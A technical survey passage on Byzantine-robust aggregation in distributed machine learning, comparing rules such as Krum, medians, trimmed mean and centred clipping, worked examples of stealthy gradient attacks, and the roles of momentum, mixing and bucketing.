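Suppose the server starts at 1 and uses τ = 1. With four faulty workers, the estimate falls until the six honest gradients balance the four clipped ones, at about 0.33. If τ is 0.1 instead, it settles at 0.85, the same as the median. With five faulty workers and τ = 1, it stops at −0.2, but only because it started near the honest gradients. Any value from −99 to −0.2 would also be stable, since the five honest and five faulty workers would push the estimate equally in opposite directions. With six faulty workers, the faulty outnumber the honest, so once the estimate is below −0.2, it falls by 0.2 per step and eventually settles near −99.3.

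That takes about 500 steps, so if the server runs a few steps per round, its result would drift slowly instead of failing suddenly. But the drift carries over if the server starts each round from the previous result.

The threshold τ is hard to choose because the value that the original guarantee requires depends on the unknown variance of the honest vectors. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) point out in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* that a very large τ gives the plain average and a very small one leaves the estimate at the starting guess. In experiments by Karimireddy and colleagues, however, the final accuracy was very stable across thresholds of 0.1, 10 and 1,000 with one, three and five steps.

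### The robustness coefficient

These guarantees use different conditions and measure different things, which makes the rules hard to compare. Allouah and colleagues introduced the robustness coefficient κ as a common measure. A rule F has coefficient κ if, for any n vectors and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the average of the group and the sum runs over its members. The left side is the squared error if S is the honest group, and the right side is κ times that group's variance. The inequality has to hold for every possible group because the server does not know which one is honest.

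In the example with four faulty workers, the median's squared error is 0.15² = 0.0225 and the honest variance is about 0.0167, so the ratio is 1.35. Bareilles and colleagues define κ as the worst such ratio, so a published figure is normally an upper limit on the true value.

*Fixing by Mixing* proves the lower bound of f/(n − 2f) by considering the case where n − f workers send 0 and f workers send 1.

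The honest group could be the n − f workers that sent 0. Their values have zero variance, so the inequality allows no error and the rule must output exactly 0.

It could also be the f workers that sent 1 together with n − 2f of those that sent 0. The faulty workers would then be the other f zeros. This group's average is f/(n − f), and its variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². The rule has to output 0 here too, because it receives the same numbers, so its squared error is f²/(n − f)². Dividing the error by the variance gives

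κ ≥ f/(n − 2f).

With ten workers and three faulty, for example, the honest group could be three ones and four zeros. Its average is 3/7, but any rule that meets the definition must output 0. At f = n/2, the second group contains only ones, so the rule would have to output both 0 and 1. This is another form of the impossibility result from the two groups of five.

With 1,001 workers, 500 of them faulty, this lower limit is 500. A rule may therefore have a valid guarantee for any honest majority and still allow an error many times larger than the disagreement among honest workers.

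### How the rules compare

The published upper limits on κ are:

| Rule | κ is at most | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, b = f | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | n > 2f | Allouah and colleagues |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | n > 2f | Allouah and colleagues |
| Krum, modified version | 5.83(n − f)/(n − 2f) | n > 2f | Bareilles and colleagues |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | (√(n − 2f) + √(2f) + f/√(n − f))²/(n − 2f), or Krum's limit if lower | n > 2f | Bareilles and colleagues |
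| Huber-type rule | 2f/(n − 3f) | n > 3f | Gaucher and colleagues |

Bulyan is missing because El Mhamdi and colleagues expressed its guarantee in other terms.

The last three rows date from 2026. Bareilles and colleagues say theirs is the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. The proof has two main steps and uses the modified score, which is the average squared distance from a vector to its n − f nearest vectors, including itself.

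- The average squared distance between two honest vectors is twice the honest variance. A vector's nearest neighbours are at least as close to it as the honest vectors are, so the average score of the honest vectors is no more than twice the variance. Multi-Krum selects the m lowest scores, and for m up to n − f their average cannot be higher than this.
- Any set of n − f neighbours includes at least n − 2f honest vectors. A vector with a low score must therefore be close to at least that many honest ones, which keeps it near the honest average.

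The claim to be first needs a qualification, because *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already bounded the error of an adapted Multi-Krum by the largest distance between any two honest vectors. However, the square of that distance can be up to 2(n − f) times the variance, so the older bound can be much weaker when there are many workers.

The new proof also helps explain why practitioners prefer Multi-Krum. When few workers are faulty, the upper limit on its coefficient starts to fall once m exceeds about 17% of n, and is lowest at m = n − f. With 100 workers, ten of them faulty, the limit falls from 6.6 for Krum to 2.6 for Multi-Krum with m = 90. For Krum itself, the same work reduced the leading constant by only 3%, from 6 to 5.83. More usefully, it showed that Krum's coefficient is at least (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2) when n is even. With 20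 workers, five of them faulty, the coefficient is between 1.5 and 8.7.

Gaucher and colleagues' rule is a form of centred clipping that sets its threshold, τ, automatically. It is related to the Huber estimator, a compromise between the mean and the median. At each step, the server sets τ to the 2f-th largest distance between a worker's vector and the current estimate. It then clips the differences as before, but divides their sum by n − f instead of n.

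After each step, the squared error is at most 2f/(n − f) times the sum of the previous squared error and the honest variance. With 20 workers and four faulty, this factor is one half. If the squared error starts at 9 times the variance, it is at most 5 times the variance after one step, 3 times after two and 2 times after three. The bound approaches the variance, so κ is 1. The factor reaches 1 when a third of the workers are faulty, and the argument then gives no bound.

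The next table applies the formulas to 20 workers:

| Faulty workers | Lower limit for any rule | Huber-type | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum | Krum | Either median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 1.9 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 2.6 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
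| 6 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 10.2 | 12.3 |
| 7 | 1.2 | none | 15.2 | 11.0 | 12.6 | 18.8 |
| 8 | 2.0 | none | 36.0 | 17.3 | 17.5 | 36.0 |
| 9 | 4.5 | none | 148.5 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 121.0 |

The Huber-type rule has the best guarantee for up to six faulty workers, but no guarantee beyond that. With seven or more, Multi-Krum has the lowest upper limit, tied with Krum at nine. The trimmed mean falls from second best to worst as the number of faulty workers grows.

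Most of these comparisons are between upper limits, so they do not prove that one rule is better than another. Bareilles and colleagues list the exact coefficients of the medians and the trimmed mean as open problems. But they proved that Multi-Krum's coefficient with m = n − f is at least 4f/(n − 2f) when n > 3f. This lower limit is higher than the Huber-type rule's upper limit when fewer than a quarter of the workers are faulty, so the Huber-type rule has the better worst case in that range.

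In a simple example of the attack behind that lower limit, three honest workers send a gradient of −1, four honest workers send 0, and three faulty workers send 0.99. The faulty gradients are slightly closer to the zeros than the −1s are, so they get slightly better scores. Multi-Krum with m = 7 keeps the zeros and the faulty gradients and drops the −1s. It outputs 0.42, while the honest average is −0.43.

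The limits for Krum and the medians in the table also stay high even with one faulty worker, which reflects a real weakness of these rules. Suppose 100 honest workers are evenly split between −1 and 1, so that their average is 0 and their variance is 1, and one faulty worker sends 1. The median is now 1, because 51 of the 101 values are 1. Krum also outputs 1, so both rules have a squared error as large as the variance. The trimmed mean, with one value removed from each end, outputs only about 0.01.

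### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues proposed a fix that works with any of these rules. Before aggregating, the server replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest vectors, including itself. It then applies the median, Krum or another rule to the n averages.

In the 101-worker example, each vector becomes the average of the 100 vectors nearest to it. For a worker that sent −1, these are all 50 of the −1s and 50 of the 1s, which average 0. For a worker that sent 1, these are all 51 of the 1s and 49 of the −1s, which average 0.02. The median of the mixed values is 0.02, and the squared error falls from 1 to 0.0004.

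Mixing works because it brings the honest vectors closer together before the aggregation rule runs. An honest worker's neighbours may include some faulty vectors, but only ones at least as close as the honest vectors they displace. Mixing takes on the order of n² distance calculations, about the same as Krum, so it is slower than a plain median.

If a rule has coefficient κ, mixing gives it a new coefficient of at most

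8f(κ + 1)/(n − f).

When one of 100 workers is faulty, mixing reduces Allouah and colleagues' original limit for Krum from 6.1 to 0.57. Chen and colleagues simplify the limit for Krum with mixing to 56f/(n − 2f), which is always 56 times the lowest value possible for any rule. Without mixing, Krum has no such fixed multiple, because its coefficient does not approach zero as the share of faulty workers approaches zero.

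When f is more than a ninth of n, the formula gives a higher limit with mixing than without it, because the factor 8f/(n − f) is greater than 1. With 17 workers, four of them faulty, mixing raises Krum's limit from 8.7 to 23.8.

Yet mixing helped a great deal in an experiment with exactly those numbers. Allouah and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with very different data at each honest worker, and tested each rule against five attacks. They also tried bucketing, which averages the vectors in small random groups before aggregation. Without any faulty workers, accuracy was 98.0%. The table gives the lowest average accuracy of each method across the five attacks:

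| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Bucketing is probably less reliable because a random group can include a distant faulty vector, while a group of nearest neighbours usually leaves it out. However, against one of the attacks, the geometric median did better alone (92.0%) than with mixing (81.3%).

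The results also show that the coefficients predict little about how a rule performs under a particular attack. With four of 17 workers faulty, the upper limit on the trimmed mean's coefficient is 3.9, while the limits for the other three rules are all above 8. Yet without mixing, the trimmed mean's lowest accuracy was less than half that of the geometric median.

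## Failures below half caused by noisy gradients

A robust rule keeps its squared error in each round below κ times the variance of the honest vectors. But training takes thousands of rounds, and attackers can choose errors that all point in the same direction. Even errors too small to notice then add up, so a faulty minority can ruin a model without ever sending a vector that looks unusual. To isolate the effect of noise, we assume for now that all workers sample from the same data, so honest gradients differ only by chance.

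Suppose a model has one parameter and the loss θ²/2. In each round, noise gives the aggregated gradient a random error of about 0.4, and attackers shift it by −0.3. In any single round, the shift looks like noise. With a step size of 0.01, the noise nearly cancels over a thousand rounds and moves θ by only about 0.03. The shift accumulates instead, so training settles around θ = 0.3, where the shifted gradient θ − 0.3 is zero, rather than around θ = 0. A smaller step size would reduce the error from the noise but not the error from the shift. On the flatter loss 0.01θ²/2, the same shift would move the result to θ = 30 and raise the excess loss from 0.045 to 4.5.

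Some aggregation rules shift the result in the same direction every round, even with no attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues describe noise with a long tail on one side, which has a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. A server that takes medians will be wrong by the same amount in every round, however many workers it has. They also trained a digit classifier on data in which each digit was half as common as the one before. All 16 workers were honest, but with Krum or either kind of median, the model learned only the two most common digits and reached 75% accuracy. The trimmed mean and centred clipping avoided this because they still use some of the rarer gradients.

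### Two attacks from 2019

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed how much damage faulty workers can do while staying within the normal variation among honest gradients. In earlier attacks, faulty workers had mostly sent extreme vectors. In this one, they all send the same vector, which differs from the honest mean by a modest number of standard deviations in every coordinate. The attackers can estimate the mean and standard deviation from their own workers' data, without seeing anyone else's.

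The size of the shift depends on how many honest workers the attackers need on their side of the median. With 24 faulty workers out of 50, the attackers need two honest values more extreme than their own. About 4% of normally distributed values lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and 4% of 50 is two, so Baruch and colleagues set the shift at 1.75. This is slightly too large, because only 26 of the 50 workers are honest and on average one of them will exceed that value. The median will often be a little below the attackers' value, but still well away from the mean.

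In the paper's main test on the image benchmark CIFAR-10, 20% of 51 workers were faulty and shifted their vectors by one standard deviation. Accuracy was 59.6% without an attack, and it fell by 66% with Krum, 52% with Bulyan, 45% with a form of trimmed mean and 28% with the plain average. These must be relative falls, because accuracy started below 66%, so Krum's model was right about 20% of the time. That is close to the 20.9% measured when every worker made the same shift, as one would expect if Krum kept choosing the attackers' vector. With only 5% of workers faulty, Krum's accuracy still fell by a third.

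The plain average did best because it diluted the shift. If a fifth of the workers shift their vectors by one standard deviation, the average shifts by only 0.2 standard deviations. Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean because its selection step discards honest vectors. With 12 faulty workers out of 51, it shortlists 27 vectors, which may include all 12 faulty ones.

Smaller shifts can do harm that barely appears in the loss. In another test, 12 of the 51 workers moved each parameter by at most 0.2 standard deviations to plant a backdoor, which makes the model give a label the attackers chose when an image contains a certain pattern of pixels. With the trimmed mean, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell from 59.6% to 55.6%, while the backdoor worked on 80.7% of images with the pattern.

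The other attack exploits the fact that an aggregated vector can be close to the true gradient and still point the wrong way. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) pointed out in *Fall of Empires* that the loss falls only if the inner product of the two vectors is positive, which a bound on the distance between them does not guarantee. As training approaches a stationary point, the true gradient shrinks towards zero but the noise does not, so an error of fixed size can eventually reverse the step.

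Their example for the median has three honest gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two faulty ones of −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1, so the server steps the wrong way. The faulty values are easy to see, but they only have to be below all the honest ones to move the median to the lowest honest value.

To defeat Krum, attackers need to send vectors close to the honest gradients. In an example with nine workers, six honest gradients range from 0 to 0.5, with a mean of 0.22, and three faulty workers all send −0.1. The faulty vectors get the lowest score because they are identical to one another and close to the two smallest honest gradients, so Krum outputs −0.1.

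Xie and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. The faulty workers, 12 against the median and 11 against Krum, sent the honest average with its sign reversed, multiplied by a constant. The median failed whether the constant was 10 or 0.1, and training stalled even when the faulty workers sent zeros. Krum rejected the reversed vector when it was ten times as long as the honest average but failed when it was the same length or shorter. The original tests of Krum had used only long reversed vectors, and those of the median had used reversed labels, so neither revealed these weaknesses. The faulty shares here, 48% for the median and 44% for Krum, are close to the most that either rule is supposed to tolerate, so Baruch and colleagues' results at 5% and 20% are better evidence that a small minority is dangerous.

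### More parameters leave more room

The size of the error that can pass unnoticed grows with the number of parameters, d. In the single-coordinate attack by El Mhamdi and colleagues, it is roughly √d times the normal amount. Their digit classifier had about 80,000 parameters, which makes the factor around 280.

The attack on that classifier used 27 faulty workers out of 57 and lasted only the first 50 epochs (passes through the training data). With Krum, or with a rule that picks the received vector with the smallest total distance to the others, the model was still useless 950 epochs later. On CIFAR-10, with 18 of 39 workers faulty and a continuous attack, Krum's accuracy was down by 33% after 1,000 epochs. On the digits, both rules still failed at a high learning rate when the faulty share was cut to 9 of 39. At a fifth of that rate, both rules withstood the attack, but training was much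 slower.

Bulyan withstood the attack at 9 of 39 because it limits the error in each coordinate to roughly σ/√d. This prevents a large error in any single coordinate, but small errors across many coordinates can still add up. An error of σ/√d in each of d coordinates gives a vector of length σ, the same length as the noise in a whole honest gradient. Baruch and colleagues' attack also worked against Bulyan because it spreads its errors this way.

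### Why the server needs a memory

All the rules attacked above treat each round separately. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this alone prevents them from reaching the minimum. Their theorem covers any method whose output stays the same if someone shuffles the workers' vectors within each round. For any such method, there is a μ-strongly convex problem on which the expected excess loss is at least of order

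(f/n)σ²/μ,

however long the run, provided that f is at least about four times the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The proof again uses two cases that the server cannot tell apart. Suppose 160 workers, up to 32 of them faulty, train a model for 1,000 rounds.

- In one case, all 160 workers are honest but their gradients are noisy. Each worker usually sends μθ, but has a 1-in-30 chance in each round of sending a value 5.5σ lower. The average gradient is therefore μθ − 0.18σ, and the loss is lowest at θ = 0.18σ/μ.
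- In the other, 128 honest workers always send exactly μθ, so the loss is lowest at θ = 0. The faulty workers imitate the noise. In each round, about five of them send the low value and the rest send μθ.

A server that does not track which worker sent each value receives the same mixture of values in both cases. The best compromise it can choose is the point halfway between the two minima, where the excess loss is σ²/(240μ). This excess is small, but more rounds would not reduce it, and it grows as the loss gets flatter.

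Recording what each worker sends across rounds would show whether the noise is real. When everyone is honest, each worker sends the low value about 33 times in 1,000 rounds. When the noise is fake, 32 workers send it about 167 times each and the others never do. This works only if the same workers are faulty throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if attackers could switch to different workers in every round, the lower bound would apply to every method.

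### Averaging over time

The simplest way to use history is worker momentum. Each honest worker i keeps a running average of its own gradients,

mᵢ ← βmᵢ + (1 − β)gᵢ,

and sends mᵢ to the server in place of the latest gradient gᵢ. The constant β is between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives more weight to the past.

Independent errors partly cancel in this average. If the model is barely moving, β = 0.9 cuts the standard deviation of the noise to 23% of the original, and β = 0.99 cuts it to 7%. A faulty worker that stays one original standard deviation from the mean is then more than four reduced standard deviations away with β = 0.9, and 14 with β = 0.99. Faulty workers can still send anything, but they must use a much smaller shift to stay hidden.

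Setting β = 0.9 reduces the variance as much as using batches 19 times as large, without extra gradient computation by the workers. But old gradients describe the loss at earlier versions of the model. The theory therefore uses small steps, so that the model changes slowly, and raises β towards 1 as the steps shrink.

It matters that the workers do the averaging, because momentum applied at the server, as is common in ordinary training, comes after aggregation, when the attackers' shift is already in the result. With server momentum, the output also doesn't depend on which worker sent which vector, so the lower bound still applies.

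With worker momentum, Karimireddy and colleagues' bound on the average squared gradient after T rounds is of order

√((σ²/T)(1/n + f/n)),

which goes to zero as T grows. Faulty workers now slow training down instead of stopping it short. With 100 workers, 20 of them faulty, the last bracket rises from 0.01 to 0.21, so reaching the same accuracy takes about 21 times as many rounds. Adding more workers shrinks 1/n but not the faulty fraction f/n.

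This result holds for any aggregation rule that meets their definition of robustness, but their proof that centred clipping meets it covers only up to about 10% faulty workers. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* extended the guarantee to any faulty minority, using existing rules such as the medians, the trimmed mean and a variant of Krum. The proof relies on the honest workers' momentum vectors drawing closer together as training proceeds. Tests on three image benchmarks supported combining robust aggregation with momentum, since each alone did poorly against some attacks.

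Karimireddy and colleagues also tested momentum on CIFAR-10 against both 2019 attacks. They used 25 workers, of which 5 were faulty for Baruch and colleagues' attack and 11 for Xie and colleagues'. Momentum generally improved every rule, and centred clipping with momentum nearly matched training without attackers.

### Variance reduction and filters

Momentum-based variance reduction corrects for outdated gradients. Each worker computes its current batch's gradient at both the current and previous models, and uses the difference to bring its running average up to date. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that with a robust rule, this makes the average squared gradient shrink in proportion to T^(−2/3) instead of T^(−1/2). Reducing it by a factor of 100 then takes 1,000 times as many rounds, compared with 10,000 times for ordinary momentum. Each round requires roughly twice as much gradient computation.

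A server can also identify faulty workers from their past gradients and exclude them. Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li proposed such a method in 2018. It relies on independent errors adding up much more slowly than errors in one direction. After 100 rounds, an honest worker's errors typically add up to about 10 standard deviations, while those of a worker with a constant shift of one standard deviation add up to 100. After 10,000 rounds, the totals are about 100 and 10,000.

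According to Karimireddy and colleagues, that method is optimal for convex losses but does not apply to non-convex ones. Allen-Zhu and co-authors later extended it to non-convex losses and proved that it reaches a local minimum, whereas the guarantees for momentum allow training to end at a saddle point. But their proof assumes that no gradient error exceeds a fixed size, which rules out even normally distributed noise. The server must also either exclude suspects permanently, and risk losing honest workers, or clear its list of suspects at intervals that are hard to choose. With momentum, the server avoids these decisions because it never labels workers as faulty.

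### The cost of noise with and without momentum

Ruan and colleagues worked out how the remaining error depends on κ. Let Δ₀ be the excess loss at the start of training. When all workers sample from the same data, their bounds on the average squared gradient for smooth, non-convex losses are, up to constant factors:

| Method | Bound after T rounds |
|---|---|
| Without momentum | (Δ₀ + σ²)/√T + κσ² |
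| With worker momentum | (Δ₀ + (1 + κ)σ²)/√T |

Without momentum, the κσ² term remains however long training runs. The server moves along the true gradient plus an error of length up to √κ·σ. Once the true gradient is shorter than that, the error can cancel or reverse it. Under the PL condition, the excess loss has a similar floor, of order κσ²/μ. Momentum removes this floor too, leaving a noise term that shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

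They also proved that the floor without momentum is unavoidable for some rules with coefficient κ. A simplified version of their example has two workers, both honest, and the loss μθ²/2. Each worker's gradient is too high or too low by σ, with equal probability. Whenever the two gradients differ, the aggregation rule subtracts √κ·σ from their average, which is the largest error that κ allows. The gradients differ half the time, so the average shift is √κ·σ/2. Training settles where the true gradient equals that shift, so the squared gradient there is κσ²/4.

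This floor can be much higher than the one in Karimireddy and colleagues' theorem. If nine of 20 workers are faulty, f/n is 0.45, but κ is at least 4.5 for any rule. However, Karimireddy and colleagues' floor applies to every method without a memory. Ruan and colleagues' floor comes from a rule designed to perform as badly as its coefficient permits, so it does not prove that the median or Krum would perform equally badly.

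Their experiments isolated the effect of noise by training a digit classifier with 17 honest workers that had similar data and used only one image per batch. The robust rules did much worse than plain averaging when the workers did not use momentum, and about as well when they did.

Momentum therefore restores the guarantee for any honest majority, but the training time can become impractical as that majority shrinks. With 500 faulty workers out of 1,001, κ is at least 500. The noise term in the bound with momentum is then at least 501 times as large as with κ = 0, and reducing it to the same level takes about 250,000 times as many rounds. Neither momentum nor a filter can extend the guarantee to the case where half the workers are faulty, because the example with two groups of five workers contains no noise and no suspicious behaviour.

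## Failures below half caused by differences in workers' data

Momentum reduces noise because noise changes from round to round, but the effect of a worker's data persists. A children's hospital, for example, sends unusual gradients in every round, and averaging them over time only makes the difference clearer. A faulty worker that always shifts its gradient in the same direction produces the same pattern, so a server that removes such workers may also remove the children's hospital.

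Any robust rule must sometimes ignore honest workers. Suppose a rule can tolerate two faulty workers out of ten, and eight workers send 0 while two send 1. The two could be faulty, and the other eight agree exactly, so the rule must output 0. But if all ten are honest, the right answer is their average, 0.2, so the squared error is 0.04, a quarter of the variance. For a rule that tolerates f faulty workers out of n, this ratio is f/(n − f), which Ruan and colleagues attribute to a 2025 result by Yang and co-authors. A rule that tolerates four faulty workers out of ten can therefore have a squared error of two thirds of the variance when everyone is honest.

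*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* measured this cost by training digit classifiers. One test used 20 honest workers and data in which each digit was rarer than the one before. Another used balanced data and 25 workers, five of them faulty. The faulty workers all copied the gradients of one honest worker, which the paper calls a mimic attack. The table gives the accuracy of each rule:

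| Rule | No attack, similar data | No attack, different data | Mimic attack, similar data | Mimic attack, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 37.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 91.5% |

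Without an attack, models trained with Krum or the medians did well when the workers had similar data, but learned to recognize only the two or three most common digits when the data differed. Noisy gradients had caused a similar failure in Karimireddy and colleagues' test. Larger batches can fix the failure caused by noise, but not the one caused by differences in the workers' data.

The mimic attack is hard to stop because every vector the server receives is an honest worker's gradient or a copy of one. The server cannot reject the copies without rejecting the original too. Five extra copies among 25 vectors move a plain average only slightly, but they can determine which worker's gradient Krum selects.

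### Measuring how much honest workers differ

When workers have different data, a guarantee needs a limit on how much the honest workers differ. Earlier work mostly assumed that the variance of the honest gradients is at most a constant G² for every model θ. Allouah and colleagues used an example with two honest workers to show that this assumption fails even for least-squares regression, one of the simplest learning tasks.

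In the paper's example, each worker has one data point, (a, b), and the model predicts b as θ times a. The loss is ½(θa − b)².

- One worker has the point (1, 0), so its loss is θ²/2 and its gradient is θ.
- The other has the point (0, 1). The prediction is 0 whatever θ is, so its loss is always ½ and its gradient is always 0.

The average gradient is θ/2, and the variance is θ²/4, which is 25 at θ = 10 and 250,000 at θ = 1,000. So no fixed G² bounds the variance for every θ.

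The variance grows here because the average gradient grows. (G,B)-dissimilarity allows for this by adding a term to the limit:

(1/(n − f)) Σ ‖∇Qᵢ(θ) − ∇Q(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇Q(θ)‖²,

where the sum runs over the honest workers, Qᵢ is worker i's loss and Q is the honest loss. At the honest minimum, ∇Q(θ) is zero, so G² limits how much the workers disagree there. B² limits how fast the disagreement grows as the model moves away. The two least-squares workers satisfy the condition with G = 0 and B = 1, because θ²/4 is exactly the square of θ/2.

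The same task can satisfy the condition with different pairs of G and B. A larger B often allows a smaller G, and any task with a fixed limit on the variance satisfies the condition with B = 0.

### A lower limit than one half

Using this condition, Allouah and colleagues proved that one half is too optimistic when B is above zero. Their theorem covers honest losses that are L-smooth and μ-strongly convex, with μ < L and G > 0. An algorithm can be (f, ε)-resilient for all such losses only if

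f/n < 1/(2 + B²) and ε ≥ (1/8μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G².

For 100 workers, with μ and G both equal to 1, the theorem gives:

| B² | f/n must be below | Most faulty workers | Lowest possible ε, 4 faulty | Lowest possible ε, 24 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 49 | 0.005 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 24 | 0.006 | 0.75 |
| 19 | 1/21 (4.8%) | 4 | 0.03 | no finite value |

The limit on the faulty share of workers is 1/(2 + B²), which equals one half when B² = 0. With B² = 19, five faulty workers out of 100 are enough to rule out any guarantee. Below the limit, the unavoidable error is small when few workers are faulty and rises steeply as their share approaches the limit.

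For non-convex losses, the same examples show that no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below ¼ · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G².

The proof uses exact gradients, so momentum and larger batches cannot reduce these errors. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) separates the final error into a part that shrinks as workers compute more gradients and a part that does not. It uses Nesterov's acceleration (a form of momentum) and variance reduction to shrink the first part about as fast as possible, but the second part remains, in proportion to G. The analysis covers only B = 0, so it does not show how the tolerable share of faulty workers falls as B grows.

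### How a quarter of the workers can create a tie

The proof adds a third group to the two groups of five from the argument for the 50 percent barrier. With one parameter, the workers' losses are:

- (α/2)(θ − z)² for f workers
- θ²/(2K) for n − 2f workers
- (α/2)θ² for the other f workers

A large K makes the losses in the middle group almost flat. If the last f workers are faulty, the honest minimum is between 0 and z, and a large K puts it close to z. If the first f workers are faulty, the honest minimum is at 0. The server receives the same losses in both cases and has to choose one model.

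Suppose B² = 2 and one of four workers is faulty, with α = 3. The simplest case has the two middle losses flat. If the first three workers are honest, their gradients are 3(θ − z), 0 and 0. The average is θ − z and the variance is 2(θ − z)², which is B² times the squared average. The condition therefore holds for any z, even with G = 0. It also holds if the last three workers are honest, since their gradients are then 0, 0 and 3θ.

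The two possible honest losses are (θ − z)²/2 and θ²/2, the same pair as in the example with two groups of five. Any output is therefore at least z²/8 above the minimum in one of the two cases, and the attacker can make z as large as it likes. The middle workers are honest in both cases, but their losses are the same at 0 and z, so they don't help the server choose between the two, and only one worker remains on each side.

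The formula 1/(2 + B²) gives the fraction of faulty workers in the smallest such tie. The tie has one steep loss on each side and B² flat losses in the middle, and one of the steep losses is false. The faulty share is therefore one worker out of two for B² = 0, one out of four for B² = 2, and one out of 21 for B² = 19. In the least-squares example, where B² = 1, adding one faulty worker to the two honest ones would be enough to create the tie.

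Nearly flat losses are common in practice, because a worker whose data contains no information about a parameter has a zero gradient for it. In Fung and colleagues' experiment, for example, only one honest worker held images of 1s.

Allouah and colleagues give the middle losses a slight curve instead of making them flat, and let z² grow in proportion to K. In the four-worker example with μ = G = 1, their formula gives z = 10 and an excess loss of about 12.5 for K = 1,200, and z = 100 and an excess loss of about 1,250 for K = 120,000. K can be arbitrarily large, so the error has no upper limit.

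Below the limit, the condition prevents K from growing without bound. Suppose a fifth worker joins the middle group and B² is still 2. If the three middle losses were flat, the honest variance would be three times the squared average gradient, which is more than the condition allows. The middle losses must therefore curve upwards, which pulls the two possible minima closer together. The proof uses K = 3 and z = 4/3, which puts the minima at 0 and 1. The best compromise is ½, and its excess loss of 1/8 is the value the theorem gives for one faulty worker out of five.

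Random choices do not help either, because the two honest losses have the same curvature and the earlier argument about the midpoint still applies.

### One digit per worker

To see whether real training fails when fewer than half the workers are faulty, Allouah and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on a tenth of the MNIST handwritten digit dataset. Each of ten honest workers held images of a single digit. One to nine additional faulty workers sent gradients with the sign reversed. The server used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by Krum, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median, and trained for 500 steps.

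All four combinations failed once more than a quarter of the workers were faulty. The experiment does not give a precise threshold, because three faulty workers make up 23% of the total and four make up 29%. The paper's appendix places the failure slightly below one quarter.

A quarter is also the theoretical limit for B² = 2, and the paper presents its theorem as the first formal justification for failures of this kind. But the experiment does not confirm the formula, because the researchers did not measure B independently. For a related comparison on MNIST, they estimated G and B from gradients at 101 points on a line between a trained model and a distant one. For each number of faulty workers, they considered only values of B² up to the theorem's limit and chose the values of G and B that gave the smallest error bound. Estimates made this way cannot be used to predict where training will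 fail.

The theorem does not require this task to fail when a quarter of the workers are faulty, either. Pixel values are bounded, so the workers' gradients in logistic regression can differ by only a limited amount. The task therefore also satisfies the condition with B = 0 and a large G, for which the limit is one half, but the large G could make the guaranteed error too big to be useful.

The experiment's one successful attack shows that these four defences can fail on this task with 29% of workers faulty. It doesn't show that every other defence would fail too, especially since all four begin with the same mixing step. The defences' success with three faulty workers doesn't prove that 23% is safe, because the test used only one attack and a better one might work with fewer faulty workers.

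The same paper also contains a case in which training survived with more than a quarter of the workers faulty, so the practical threshold depends on the task. Seven honest workers each held one data point from a small regression dataset, and three faulty workers joined them, making up 30% of the total. With mixing and the trimmed mean, training converged under four attacks, including sign reversal and the mimic attack, though more slowly than without faulty workers.

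### Bucketing

Bucketing was an early attempt to stop robust rules from ignoring honest workers with unusual data. The server shuffles the n vectors, divides them into groups of s, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. Suppose 50 honest workers send −1 and 50 send 1. With s = 2, about half the pairs contain one of each and average 0. The other pairs are split equally between −1 and 1, so the median of the averages is 0, the correct answer.

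The drawback is that one faulty vector can corrupt its whole group's average. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* proves that averaging in groups of s divides the expected variance by s but can multiply the faulty share by s. With two faulty workers out of 20, groups of four give five averages, of which up to two are faulty. Groups of five give four averages, and if two, or half of them, are faulty, no robust rule can help.

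For this reason, the paper sets s to the share of faulty inputs the rule can tolerate divided by the share of workers that are faulty, rounded down. For either median, which tolerates just under one half, this gives groups of four when 10% of workers are faulty. Once a quarter are faulty, each group has one worker, so there is no averaging. For Krum, whose guarantee with bucketing covers only faulty shares below a quarter, averaging stops at 12.5%. Bucketing therefore improves accuracy when few workers are faulty, but it cannot increase the number of faulty workers that a rule tolerates.

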